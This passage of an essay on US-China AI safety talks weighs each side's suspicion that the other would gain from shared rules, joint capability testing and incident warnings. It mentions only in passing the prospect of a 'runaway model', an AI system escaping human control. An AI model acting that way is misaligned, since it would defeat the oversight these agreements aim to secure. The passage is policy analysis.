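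The suspicion is reasonable for joint work on dangerous-capability tests, and for a limit that stops the leader while letting the follower grow. It is much less reasonable for incident warnings, since a country can warn about a runaway model without explaining how to build one. The talks also have not visibly slowed the United States, which tightened its chip controls three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

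Chinese officials have the opposite suspicion, that Americans will use safety rules to keep China behind. According to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the two countries "each see the other as the problem". But a single agreement can't shift the balance of power against both of them. If each refuses the same text because it thinks the other would gain ground, at least one has misjudged the text's effects. Working through the text clause by clause might show which one, though a government that found it would gain ground would have little reason to say so.
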